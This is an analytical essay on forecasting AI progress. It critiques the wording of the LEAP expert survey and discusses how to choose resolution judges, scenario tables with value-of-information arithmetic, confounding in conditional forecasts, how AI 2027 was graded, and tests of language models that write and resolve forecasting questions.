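Bouchard (2025) had already raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, using an analogy in which forecasters are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since the question was asked. The true figure will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who thinks an eruption is 30% likely minimizes her expected squared error by answering 30%, although she is sure the figure won't be 30%. In this special case, where the volcanologists all agree and are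 right, the expected share equals the probability of an eruption, but experts rarely agree that closely about AI.

### The correction and the defence

By 2 December, less than three weeks after Bouchard's post, the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel, also records the change.

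The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show which question people thought they were answering. The item was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. Others probably misread it too, since the researchers themselves had described the question in three ways.

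The institute asked how the panel would vote because votes can be counted. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, which would leave no way to score a direct forecast of "rapid progress". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that a group's judgement is more trustworthy than an individual's. He gave the example of a stubborn expert called Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's forecast of what his colleagues will say is still useful, and researchers can reward him for getting it right.

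In reply, titotal argues that a single number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it, or because they think the panel will choose at random.

Karger also objected that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but notes that few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general. So a busy reader was quite likely to quote this one on its own.

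The institute's case for asking about votes seems good, but its case for reporting the answers as probabilities of the scenarios is much weaker, because that works only if the panel is nearly unanimous and reliable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) repeats the mistake. It uses the same three scenarios and describes the answers as each person's probability that the world will end up in each. However, at least one question in the survey asked people to imagine a panel in 2030 and give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This is better than asking for the share of votes, because the answer is a probability, but it is still the probability of a panel's choice rather than of the scenario itself.

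LEAP made a similar improvement in spring 2026. It defined AGI and asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert answered 80%. LEAP then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute put these results under a heading about when experts expect AGI, which again leaves out the panel. For someone who gave both median answers, the chance of a majority agreeing by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, but the heading could suggest even odds of AGI by then.

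### Separating beliefs about AI from beliefs about judges

titotal suggests asking several shorter questions instead:

1. How likely are slow, moderate and rapid progress?
2. How likely is each scenario to be the panel's most common choice?
3. If progress really is rapid, what share of the panel will say so? (The same for slow and moderate.)

Nobody can score the answers to question 1 objectively, but they show what people believe about AI. Researchers can score question 2 once the panel votes. They can also score the part of question 3 about the scenario that turns out to be true, if people can agree which one that is. Comparing the answers also makes misunderstandings easier to find. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and trusts the panel almost completely, but gives a 70% chance that it will choose "rapid", has probably misread something.

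This takes people more time, and titotal would drop question 2 or 3 if the set were too complicated. Question 3 seems the better one to drop, because it again asks for a share of votes. The first two would be enough to show whether people expect the panel to be wrong.

### When the lowest option is already ambitious

Bouchard originally objected that respondents had no option below "slow", although Bouchard thought there was less than one chance in a thousand that AI would have all the abilities in the slow scenario by the end of 2030. As evidence, Bouchard notes that the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, though that question has stricter conditions than the scenario does. Offering the slow scenario as the minimum could lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

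Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. LEAP had told them that reasonable people might disagree with its descriptions, and that some abilities could advance faster than others. It had also asked what AI would be able to do, whether or not anyone used it. Adding more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. But Murphy agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best match" wording with the results.

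Part of the complaint is weaker now. By November 2026, the best models could finish METR software tasks that take a person about a working week, which suggests AI has already reached, or nearly reached, the slow scenario's standard for software. This isn't certain, because METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs. But it would have been a mistake to make the slow scenario much slower for software.

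The question still has two structural problems. Panelists would have to choose the same answer whether AI progress stopped in 2025 or AI became able to do half of all day-long freelance jobs. Each scenario also bundles several outcomes, with no rule for what to do if only some of them occur. If software engineering is fully automated in 2030 but robots still struggle with dishwashers, one judge might choose "rapid" and another "moderate" even if they agree on all the facts. Asking about software and robots separately would avoid this.

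The same scenarios now appear in other forecasts. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asks about catastrophes assuming slow or rapid progress. If people picture different worlds when they read "rapid", their answers will differ partly for that reason.

### Other kinds of judges

Instead of a large panel, question writers can use a standing council, like the one in Parallel's 2019 project. A council can apply the same standards to many questions and replace members who leave, but someone has to keep it running.

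Other questions rely on one person's judgment. Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* was about a prediction for 2025 that Rob Toews made in Forbes. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's verdict in his review of the year, even if the creator or others disagreed. This made the rule clear, and the creator could bet without being able to choose the answer. But Toews was marking his own prediction, which gave him a reason to be generous. The market resolved No despite this incentive.

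The person who writes a question can also judge it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve after a system meets Barnett's criteria, based on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling that system AGI. The creator knows what they meant to ask, but nobody else can be sure what will convince them.

The weakest option is to rely on an unnamed group of judges. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement by "industry experts", but left unclear which experts counted and how many had to agree. One trader rejected this criterion, objecting that such experts are biased, and asked for a scientific test instead.

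| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large panel | One person's vote rarely matters | Members change before the vote |
| Standing council | Consistent across questions | Needs someone to maintain it |
| Named individual | Quick, and easy to understand | One person's bias decides the answer |
| Question's author | Knows the intent | May have a stake, or lose interest |
| Unnamed experts | Easy to write | Nobody knows whom to ask |

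### Choosing the judges and writing their instructions

For an important question, five to nine named judges are probably a good compromise. If each judge has an 80% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97% of the time. But people who work together or read the same sources make many of the same mistakes, so seven people with different views are better than twenty from one company.

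Judges shouldn't own shares in AI developers or bet on the question. They also shouldn't forecast it if a good score would earn them anything. LEAP's panelists both forecast and vote, but one panelist among hundreds of experts can do little to make their own forecast come true, whereas a judge on a panel of three easily could.

Before the question opens, the writer should ask the judges how they would vote today. When LEAP described its slow scenario in 2025, some respondents said that AI had already reached it, while Bouchard thought it almost impossible by 2030. People who disagree this much about the present will probably disagree about the future, even if they have the same evidence. The writer can then clarify the definition or publish the votes so that forecasters know how the judges apply it.

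The imaginary forecaster might write these instructions for her ultimate question:

*Seven named judges will vote between 15 and 31 January 2029 on whether this statement is true: "By 31 December 2028, AI systems could do at least 95% of the research work that staff at leading AI developers did in 2025, as well as those staff and at no greater cost."*

- *Judge what AI systems could do, even if no company used them in that way.*
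- *Weight each kind of work by the hours that staff spent on it in 2025.*
- *Use any public evidence, and anything that a developer shows to all the judges.*
- *Vote yes or no without discussing it first, and publish a short explanation.*
- *The question resolves Yes if more than half of the votes are yes. A tie means No.*

The second rule addresses the problem raised by the robots and the dishwashers. Without it, one judge could count only the choice of research directions, while another could treat that as one task among hundreds. The cost rule follows LEAP, which counted an ability only if AI could do the work reliably and for no more than a professional's 2025 salary.

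Some judges will no longer be available when the time comes. Metaculus' weaker general-AI question can stay open until 2200, but its committee includes the question's author, and the criteria don't name a replacement. Even over ten years the risk is large. If each of three judges has a 5% chance of dropping out in any year, there is only about a 21% chance that all three will still be there at the end. The forecaster could add another rule:

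*Three reserves, in a published order, will replace judges who can't vote or who join an AI developer. If fewer than five people vote, the organisers will annul the question.*

A promise to find "suitable experts" later is not a good substitute, because whoever chooses them will know by then what they are likely to say. But a panel can be a useful backup for questions with a normal resolution source. In the economic survey that used LEAP's scenarios, the question of how much electricity AI consumes is resolved using credible reports. If no such reports exist, at least three experts will help the institute decide the answer.

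### Bundle, panel or both

A bundle is better if the tests already exist, someone has a reason or obligation to keep running them, and most people who disagree about U would accept the result. If any of these is missing, the writer should use a panel, provided she can name judges and reserves now. If she can't, it is better to ask about one narrower ability than to leave a broad concept to unnamed experts.

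A bundle of tests and a panel of judges are both worth using when the deadline is more than about two years away or a lot depends on the answer. They should be separate questions with the same deadline. A single question that required a system to pass the tests and convince the judges couldn't resolve Yes until both had happened, and one that accepted either would resolve Yes once the weaker standard was met. With two questions, a disagreement is informative. If a system passes the tests but the judges say No, the tests were probably too easy or developers had trained for them. If the judges say Yes while the bundle remains open, the system may lack an ability that the judges considered unimportant, or nobody may have run one of the tests. The market on whether Barnett's criteria are too weak is a small example of such a pair. At one point, it put the chance that they are at 76%, though very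 few people had traded on it.

The imaginary forecaster needs a panel for her ultimate question, because nobody runs a set of tests that covers nearly all AI research. She could add a small bundle of existing tests, such as replicating papers and improving training code, and name an organisation that has agreed to run them in December 2028.

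## Combining questions to tell scenarios apart

A single answer usually fits more than one account of where AI is heading. If the record score on a research benchmark rises in 2027, AI may be about to take over AI research, or it may be improving steadily while people stay in charge of the work for another decade. Even the best yes-or-no question can't fully distinguish three equally likely scenarios, because that takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information and its answer provides at most 1 bit on average.

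Asking more questions helps only if rival views predict different answers. Epoch AI describes the 2025 survey of AI progress as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research leads to a surge in AI's abilities, but the results did little to distinguish that view from its rivals.

### A table of scenarios

To build a better set of questions, a writer can describe two to four rival scenarios, list what each leads her to expect by fixed dates, and keep the questions whose expected answers differ between scenarios. She can't cover every possible future. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, started its AI scenarios from a list of 25 parameters. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 33.5 million combinations.

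The imaginary forecaster, whose deadline is the end of 2028, might use these three scenarios:

- **Takeoff (40%):** AI speeds up its own development and can do nearly all AI research by the deadline.
- **Steady (40%):** AI improves at about today's pace, but people still have to choose the research directions.
- **Stall (20%):** Progress slows sharply because money, electricity or ideas run short.

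Her ultimate question resolves yes only under takeoff, so the 40% matches her earlier forecast. She then estimates how likely each of five indicators is under each scenario. All the numbers are invented.

| By the end of 2027 | Takeoff | Steady | Stall | VOI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR publishes a 50% time horizon above 250 hours | 85% | 50% | 5% | 0.29 |
| An outside assessor finds progress at a leading developer at least three times as fast as it used to be | 60% | 10% | 5% | 0.24 |
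| AI agents replicate most of a year's leading papers | 75% | 45% | 10% | 0.18 |
| A leading developer cuts its spending on computing power | 5% | 10% | 60% | 0.18 |
| The record score on a research benchmark rises | 95% | 95% | 70% | 0.06 |

Here, VOI is measured against her uncertainty about which scenario is right, which starts at 1.52 bits. The replication question has a higher VOI than the 0.125 bits it had for the ultimate question alone, because it also helps distinguish steady progress from a stall.

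She can drop the benchmark question, since a yes is equally likely under takeoff and steady progress. The spending question doesn't distinguish those two scenarios either, but it is the only question where a yes would be evidence of a stall. Without it, her only evidence for a stall would be a series of noes, and some of those could just mean that nobody had run a test or published a report.

Suppose the questions about the time horizon, replication and the record score resolve yes, and the other two resolve no. She multiplies her starting probability for each scenario by the chance of each answer, in the order of the table:

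- Takeoff: 0.4 × 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.092
- Steady: 0.4 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.45 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.069
- Stall: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.0003

Dividing by the total gives 57% for takeoff, 43% for steady progress and 0.2% for a stall. The five answers have nearly ruled out a stall but have hardly helped her tell takeoff from steady progress, the distinction she cares about most. If the assessor had also found that progress had tripled, the probability of takeoff would be 95%. A set therefore needs, for each pair of scenarios, at least one question that strongly separates them.

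Even a good set of questions leaves a lot of uncertainty. The questions about the time horizon, the assessment and spending would together provide 0.58 bits on average, or 38% of what she needs to identify the scenario. She should also keep some probability for futures that fit none of the three scenarios, which the table leaves out for simplicity.

### When two questions give the same answer

The multiplication above is valid only if the answers are independent once she knows which scenario is true. They probably aren't, because long time horizons and successful replications both depend on how well AI agents write code. One breakthrough in programming could produce both, so the 0.2% for a stall is too low.

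The information from two questions together is

I(U; C1, C2) = I(U; C1) + I(U; C2 | C1)

The last term is what the second answer adds for someone who already knows the first. For example, a forecaster could ask one question about each of two programming benchmarks. Either question alone has the same numbers as the original replication question, so a yes would move the forecaster from 40% to 60% on U.

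| How the two answers are related | First answer | Second answer adds | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| They agree 90% of the time, whether or not U is true | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.140 |
| They are related only through U | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.229 |

If the benchmarks were related only through U, two yeses would raise her probability to 77%. If they agree 90% of the time, two yeses would raise it to only 62%, barely above the 60% she would reach from one. In that case, a different kind of question could easily be a better second choice than the other benchmark, even if it scored only 0.05 bits by itself.

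This kind of overlap is common in AI. Todd notes that METR's time horizons correlate well with Anthropic's internal capability index, which makes sense if both rely heavily on programming tasks. In Epoch AI's study of acceleration, the three measures that sped up all seem to have done so because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who treated them as three independent signs of acceleration would have overcounted the evidence.

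Similar growth rates can have separate causes, though. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the effective computing power behind AI models were all growing about tenfold a year. The post calls this "a bit suspicious" but treats coincidence as the more likely explanation. Asking whether a surprise in one measure would change the forecast for another is a more useful check for overlap than comparing their growth rates.

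Sometimes two answers are more informative together than separately. Very capable AI might be safe if people know how to align it, and poor alignment methods might not matter much if AI stays weak, but the combination of very capable AI and poor alignment methods would be alarming. Ten of the 25 alignment questions in the conditional-trees study joined two themes in a way McCaslin and colleagues hadn't found on the forecasting platforms, and eight of those used "and". One question asked whether, by 2070, spending on computing power would be high, experts would consider alignment very difficult and attention from politicians would be too low. The worried experts gave it about 10% of the maximum VOI, their second-highest score. But each condition added with "and" makes a yes less likely, and a no doesn't show which condition failed.

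### Sixteen combinations of four indicators

The most thorough way to deal with overlap between questions is to ask about every combination of answers. McCaslin and colleagues tried this with four of the questions that their sceptical superforecasters had rated highly: the lockout, cheap extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths caused by AI, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. For each combination, seven superforecasters gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of human extinction from AI if it did.

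The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%. A spreadsheet calculated the overall chance of extinction that each person's answers implied, so they could check it against what they believed. The researchers considered the task too laborious to give to the worried experts.

If all four events happened, the group's estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high as before. If none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. In a simplified version with only the pathogens and the million deaths, the group gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen. If they did, its estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%.

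Separate ratings couldn't have produced these figures. In the main survey, the four events raised the risk by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying the group's starting estimate of 0.25% by all four factors gives a 354% chance of extinction, which is impossible. One event alone multiplied the risk by 23 in the main survey, yet all four together multiplied it by less than 11 in the later survey. This is partly because the main survey averaged each person's ratio, so one extreme answer had a large effect, while the later survey averaged the probabilities first and then calculated the ratio.

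The starting estimate had also changed between the two surveys. One superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, which accounts for most of the rise in the average from 0.25% to 0.94%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the forecasters changed their minds because of events in the intervening months or because they had thought through the combinations.

Each new question doubles the work of asking about every combination. Ten indicators would have 1,024 combinations, each needing two numbers. The scenario table is an approximation that takes less work, since five indicators and three scenarios require only 15 conditional probabilities plus the starting probabilities. A sensible compromise is to use the table for the whole set and ask about all the combinations only for the two or three indicators that seem most likely to overlap.

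### Question clusters and issue decomposition

Planners in government and business have long used scenarios without attaching probabilities to them. This helps them imagine surprises, but not decide which future to prepare for. Forecasters can give good probabilities, but only for narrow questions. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020, in Foreign Affairs) proposed linking the two methods through clusters of questions that give early signs of which scenario is arriving.

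Their example used four scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". Questions for the triumphant scenario included whether China would control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. No single answer would be strong evidence for a scenario, but if the forecasts all moved in the same direction, American planners could treat that as a warning and might reconsider their strategy before the events happened.

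The example covers only one of the four scenarios. To tell them apart, planners would also need to know how likely each answer is under the other three. Growth above 10% is good evidence for a triumphant China only if it is much less likely under the others.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a procedure that grew partly out of this proposal. The company Cultivate Labs developed it from methods used in US intelligence, and an early version supported Foretell, a public forecasting site run by a Georgetown University think tank. The method starts with a broad question and works down to things that forecasters can predict:

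| Level | What the imaginary forecaster might write |
|---|---|
| Strategic question | Will AI take over AI research? |
| Driver | How good AI agents are at research |
| Sub-driver | Whether they can run experiments without help |
| Signal | The share of published results they can reproduce |
| Forecasting question | The replication question |

Once forecasts come in, analysts work back up the tree in a stage called recomposition, relying on subject experts to judge how the forecasts fit together. They then present the results as a report, a dashboard or an index.

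The tree makes it harder to forget a whole subject, such as regulation or the supply of chips. But it can give equal space to branches of very unequal importance, and two branches can lead to nearly the same question. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman address the first problem by using VOI to filter the questions. Their method starts from several scenarios instead of one broad question, and feeds the forecasts back into them. If an answer contradicts one of a scenario's main assumptions, the team reconsiders the scenario.

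### AI 2027, a scenario written to be checked

Most scenarios are too vague to grade. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". In their scenario, published that April, a fictional company automates its own research, and AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later. One of them wrote in a discussion of *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario was at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he had expected slower progress.

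Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with the world after its first nine months. They gave each numerical prediction a pace. If the scenario had a measure reach some level in six months and it took ten, the pace would be 6/10, or 60%. These were some of the results:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
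| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| AI's effect on the speed of software research | A growing speed-up | Behind, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of the starting point |

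For METR's 80% time horizon, the pace was 104% using a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, or 66% using the curve they originally published, which contained a mistake. This is a good reason to publish the exact numbers behind a graph.

The overall estimate in February 2026 was that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the final acceleration began about 21 months after publication and ended after about 33. At 65% of that pace, the start moves to 21/0.65 = 32 months and the end to 33/0.65 = 51 months, so the acceleration would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

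The 65% depends heavily on how the authors grouped the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, but the 15 predictions taken individually had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The authors preferred categories because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what it would achieve.

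Suppose seven predictions about computing power are at 100% of the predicted pace, and eight others, two in each of four categories, are at 50%. The mean of the 15 predictions is 73%, while the mean of the five category averages is 60%. Grouping by category seems right here, since the seven predictions overlap so much. But the choice of categories is also a matter of judgement, and writers should make it before they know the results.

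A note from July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. They had also changed the set of predictions, removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and splitting the research speed-up into public and internal versions. They left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't measure only how much progress had sped up.

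Other people can grade the same scenario differently. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that reality was only about a month behind the scenario. Being one month behind after six months means moving at about 83% of the scenario's pace.

In November 2026, one piece of evidence mattered more than the averages. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance three months earlier. They all now expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

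In August, the speed-up of research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The speed-up is also the measure most closely tied to the scenario's subject, so an average that gives it the same weight as a company's stock-market value can hide the most important information.

A more basic weakness of a pace figure is that it compares reality with only one scenario. A world in which AI never automates research could also have had fast-growing revenue and data centres in 2025. *AI 2027* invited people to write alternative scenarios and offered prizes for the best ones, and critics' predictions can also provide a comparison. *My AI Predictions for 2027* lists what a sceptic expected by the end of that year, and the *AI 2027* author who replied agreed with most of it as a median forecast. He picked out the few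 predictions he thought less than 50% likely to be right, such as that AI still wouldn't be able to tell novel, funny jokes. Most of the list therefore couldn't show which of them was right, and a question writer should start with the exceptions. Jokes would be hard to judge, however, and have little to do with whether AI can automate research.

### Conditional pairs

A scenario table needs the probability of one event given another. Metaculus collects such forecasts through conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate how likely an event is if another event happens and if it doesn't. Metaculus calls the condition the parent question and the event the child question. In one example, the parent question is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing will have at least 5% of the market in March 2024, and the child question is about a fall in the value of Google's owner, Alphabet.

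Two people can give the same forecasts for Bing and for Alphabet and still disagree about how the two are connected. A conditional pair makes that disagreement visible. Together with a forecast for the parent question, it also provides all the numbers needed to calculate VOI. But only one half of the pair can be scored, and on a prediction market the organisers have to refund everyone who traded on the other half.

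People often want to read these pairs as policy advice, which can badly mislead them. Suppose forecasters give a 15.5% chance of a major AI disaster in 2028 if the US Congress passes a strict safety law in 2027, and a 9.8% chance if it doesn't. These forecasts alone don't show that the law is dangerous, though it would be natural to read them that way.

But the same forecasters may believe that the law would reduce the risk by a third. They also think there is a 30% chance of an alarming AI incident early in 2027, which would make both the law and a later disaster more likely:

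| | Chance of the law | Disaster with the law | Disaster without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incident (30%) | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| No alarming incident (70%) | 10% | 4% | 6% |

In both rows, the law reduces the risk. But if Congress passes the law, there is a 72% chance that an alarming incident came first, compared with 16% if it doesn't. The pair therefore mostly compares a year with an alarming incident to a year without one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a similar example, in which voters elect a party because the economy is already bad, and the economy then stays bad.

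To find the effect of the law, the forecaster has to give the incident the same probability in both cases:

- With the law: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 8.8%
- Without it: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 6% = 13.2%

This calculation gives the right answer only if the incident is the sole common cause. There would be others, such as how fast AI is improving, who controls Congress and what officials have learned in secret. A causal answer needs forecasts for every combination of the causes that matter, and ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could work through that many cheaply, although it isn't yet clear how good they are at conditional questions. The forecaster must also leave out of these combinations anything the law itself would change, such as how carefully companies test their models, because holding it fixed would hide part of the law's effect.

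Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can observe the same year both with and without a given law. To get around this, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This should show how much worse forecasters are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, though the gap may be different in the real world.

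A writer who can't ask about every common cause can reduce the problem by opening the pair shortly before the vote. By then everyone knows whether an alarming incident has happened, so forecasters can infer less about it from the result. The writer could also limit the pair to a narrow win and a narrow defeat, since the circumstances behind the two are likely to be similar. Most votes aren't close, however, so the forecasts would usually go unscored.

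The uncorrected pair still suits someone who only wants to know which scenario is arriving. If Congress passes the law, the imaginary forecaster should raise her estimate of the risk, because the law is a sign that something alarming has probably happened. But a member of Congress deciding how to vote needs the corrected figures.

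## Using language models to write, screen and resolve questions

Scenario tables and conditional pairs need more questions and probabilities than a few busy experts can supply. Language models can produce both for a few dollars, and researchers have tested how well they write questions, screen out bad ones, forecast, and decide the answers.

Early assessments of how well language models write forecasting questions conflicted. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, late 2025) is a professional question writer's sceptical account of trying to get leading models to write solid ones. In January 2026, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, estimated in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that about 96% of their system's questions were sound. Both assessments could be right,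 because the FutureSearch system discarded nine of every ten questions its models wrote.

### From 2,500 pieces of text to 1,499 questions

The system relies on AI agents that can search the web. It has six stages:

1. **Collecting seeds.** The team gathered 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. When models had no such starting point, their ideas were repetitive or too broad.
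2. **Proposing.** For each seed, an agent suggested one to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073. Without web search, models tended to invent resolution sources or ask about events that organisers had already postponed.
3. **Refining.** A second agent added exact resolution criteria to each question.
4. **Checking.** Separate agents rated each question's quality, its clarity and whether another agent would be able to resolve it. A question needed the top mark on all three. A fourth agent made a quick forecast to detect trivial questions, but there were so few that the team kept them.
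5. **Removing duplicates.** Software grouped questions with similar meanings, and a language model looked for true duplicates in each group. This left 1,499 questions.
6. **Resolving.** After the deadlines, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. If they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also ruled on the question.

The design depends on the assumption that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one. That seems true for faults such as a missing date, but it is less clear that a model can recognise which questions matter.

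None of the 12 topics in the finished set was AI. In *Paper-to-Forecast*, Hillebrandt (2026) used FutureSearch's tools to build a pipeline that drafts questions from research papers and similar texts, including METR's original paper on time horizons. One agent reviews each draft as a hostile expert would, another looks for loopholes and sources that might fail, and a third repairs or rejects the question. Six projects produced more than 300 ideas and 16 finished questions, for about $15 to $30 in total. The questions resolve in late 2027, so they have no track record yet.

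By default, this pipeline keeps only five ideas per project after its first filter. Somebody should also read the rejected ideas, because the quick first round in the conditional-trees study did not reliably predict which questions people would later find informative. Hillebrandt's reports make this easy by listing the rejected ideas with their scores.

Some researchers generate questions from old news instead, because the answers are already available. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this favours events that happened, since newspapers seldom report that an event didn't happen. The wording can also give away the answer. In one test, a simple classifier that did no reasoning about the future got 55% of four-option questions right, when guessing would get 25%. A writer who uses such questions to choose an AI forecaster could easily pick one that is good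 at spotting clues in the wording but poor at forecasting.

### How often the resolvers were right

An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand and found that the system had made four mistakes. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the system's error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The figure of 96% for sound questions comes from the same sample, in which three questions needed annulment because data weren't available. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the sources for the other two questions didn't publish the required figure. These results don't show that the automated questions were better than Metaculus's, about 8% of which have been annulled. The interval for the automated questions' annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, and they all resolved within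 about three months, which left little time for problems to arise.

"Sound" is also a low standard for a question, since it doesn't rule out trivial ones. Expert forecasters who rated 149 of the questions accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The resolvers had particular trouble showing that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US government would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports of it and got the answer wrong, because additions to the list aren't always reported. Agents also struggled with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF documents. These problems matter for questions about AI, which often depend on interactive leaderboards and long safety reports.

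Adding more agents helps only if they make different mistakes. Two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed on about 100 with a third Gemini agent that had different instructions. Together, the three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from Claude, which saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents had disagreed.

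For a small set of questions, it makes sense for a person to confirm every answer. With a 5% error rate and 20 questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Resolving questions carefully by hand took an average of 13 minutes each, so checking all 20 would take a little over four hours.

### Using market prices to grade questions

A question can be perfectly sound and tell nobody anything. Dai and colleagues therefore built CruxBench, which grades models on the VOI of the questions they write:

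1. Take a yes-or-no market on Polymarket as the ultimate question, and pick a random window of up to 30 days while it was open.
2. Give a model up to ten news articles from before the window, and ask for one indicator question that will resolve within it.
3. Have another model, with access to later news, decide the answer and when the evidence for it appeared.
4. Compare the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after. The indicator's score is the KL divergence between the two prices, or zero if the indicator can't be resolved.

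The score for a single question depends on which outcome happened, while its VOI is the average score over both possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a market shared the imaginary forecaster's beliefs about the layoffs question, which has a VOI of 0.020 bits. If the layoffs happened, the price would rise from 40% to 95% and the question would score 1.006 bits. If they didn't, the price would fall to 38.9% and the question would score 0.0004 bits. Neither score equals the VOI. Calculating VOI directly would also require the probability of a yes, and there is usually no market for that.

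Averaging solves the problem. Out of 100 similar questions, about two would resolve yes, so the average score would be

(2 × 1.006 + 98 × 0.0004) / 100 ≈ 0.02 bits

This works only if the market's later prices match its earlier ones on average. Dai and colleagues checked 2,088 resolved indicators and found that, at every price level, the average later price was within one percentage point of the average earlier price. CruxBench can therefore show which model writes more informative questions, but a writer can't use it to decide which of her five drafts is best.

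### Most questions were resolvable, few were informative

Eight models each wrote one indicator for each of 293 markets. These are some of the results:

| Writer | Average VOI (bits) | 95% interval | Resolvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009–0.023 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007–0.020 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.019 | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.016 | 86.0% |
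| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005–0.013 | 93.9% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006–0.009 | |
| Hindsight ceiling | 0.129 | 0.100–0.157 | |

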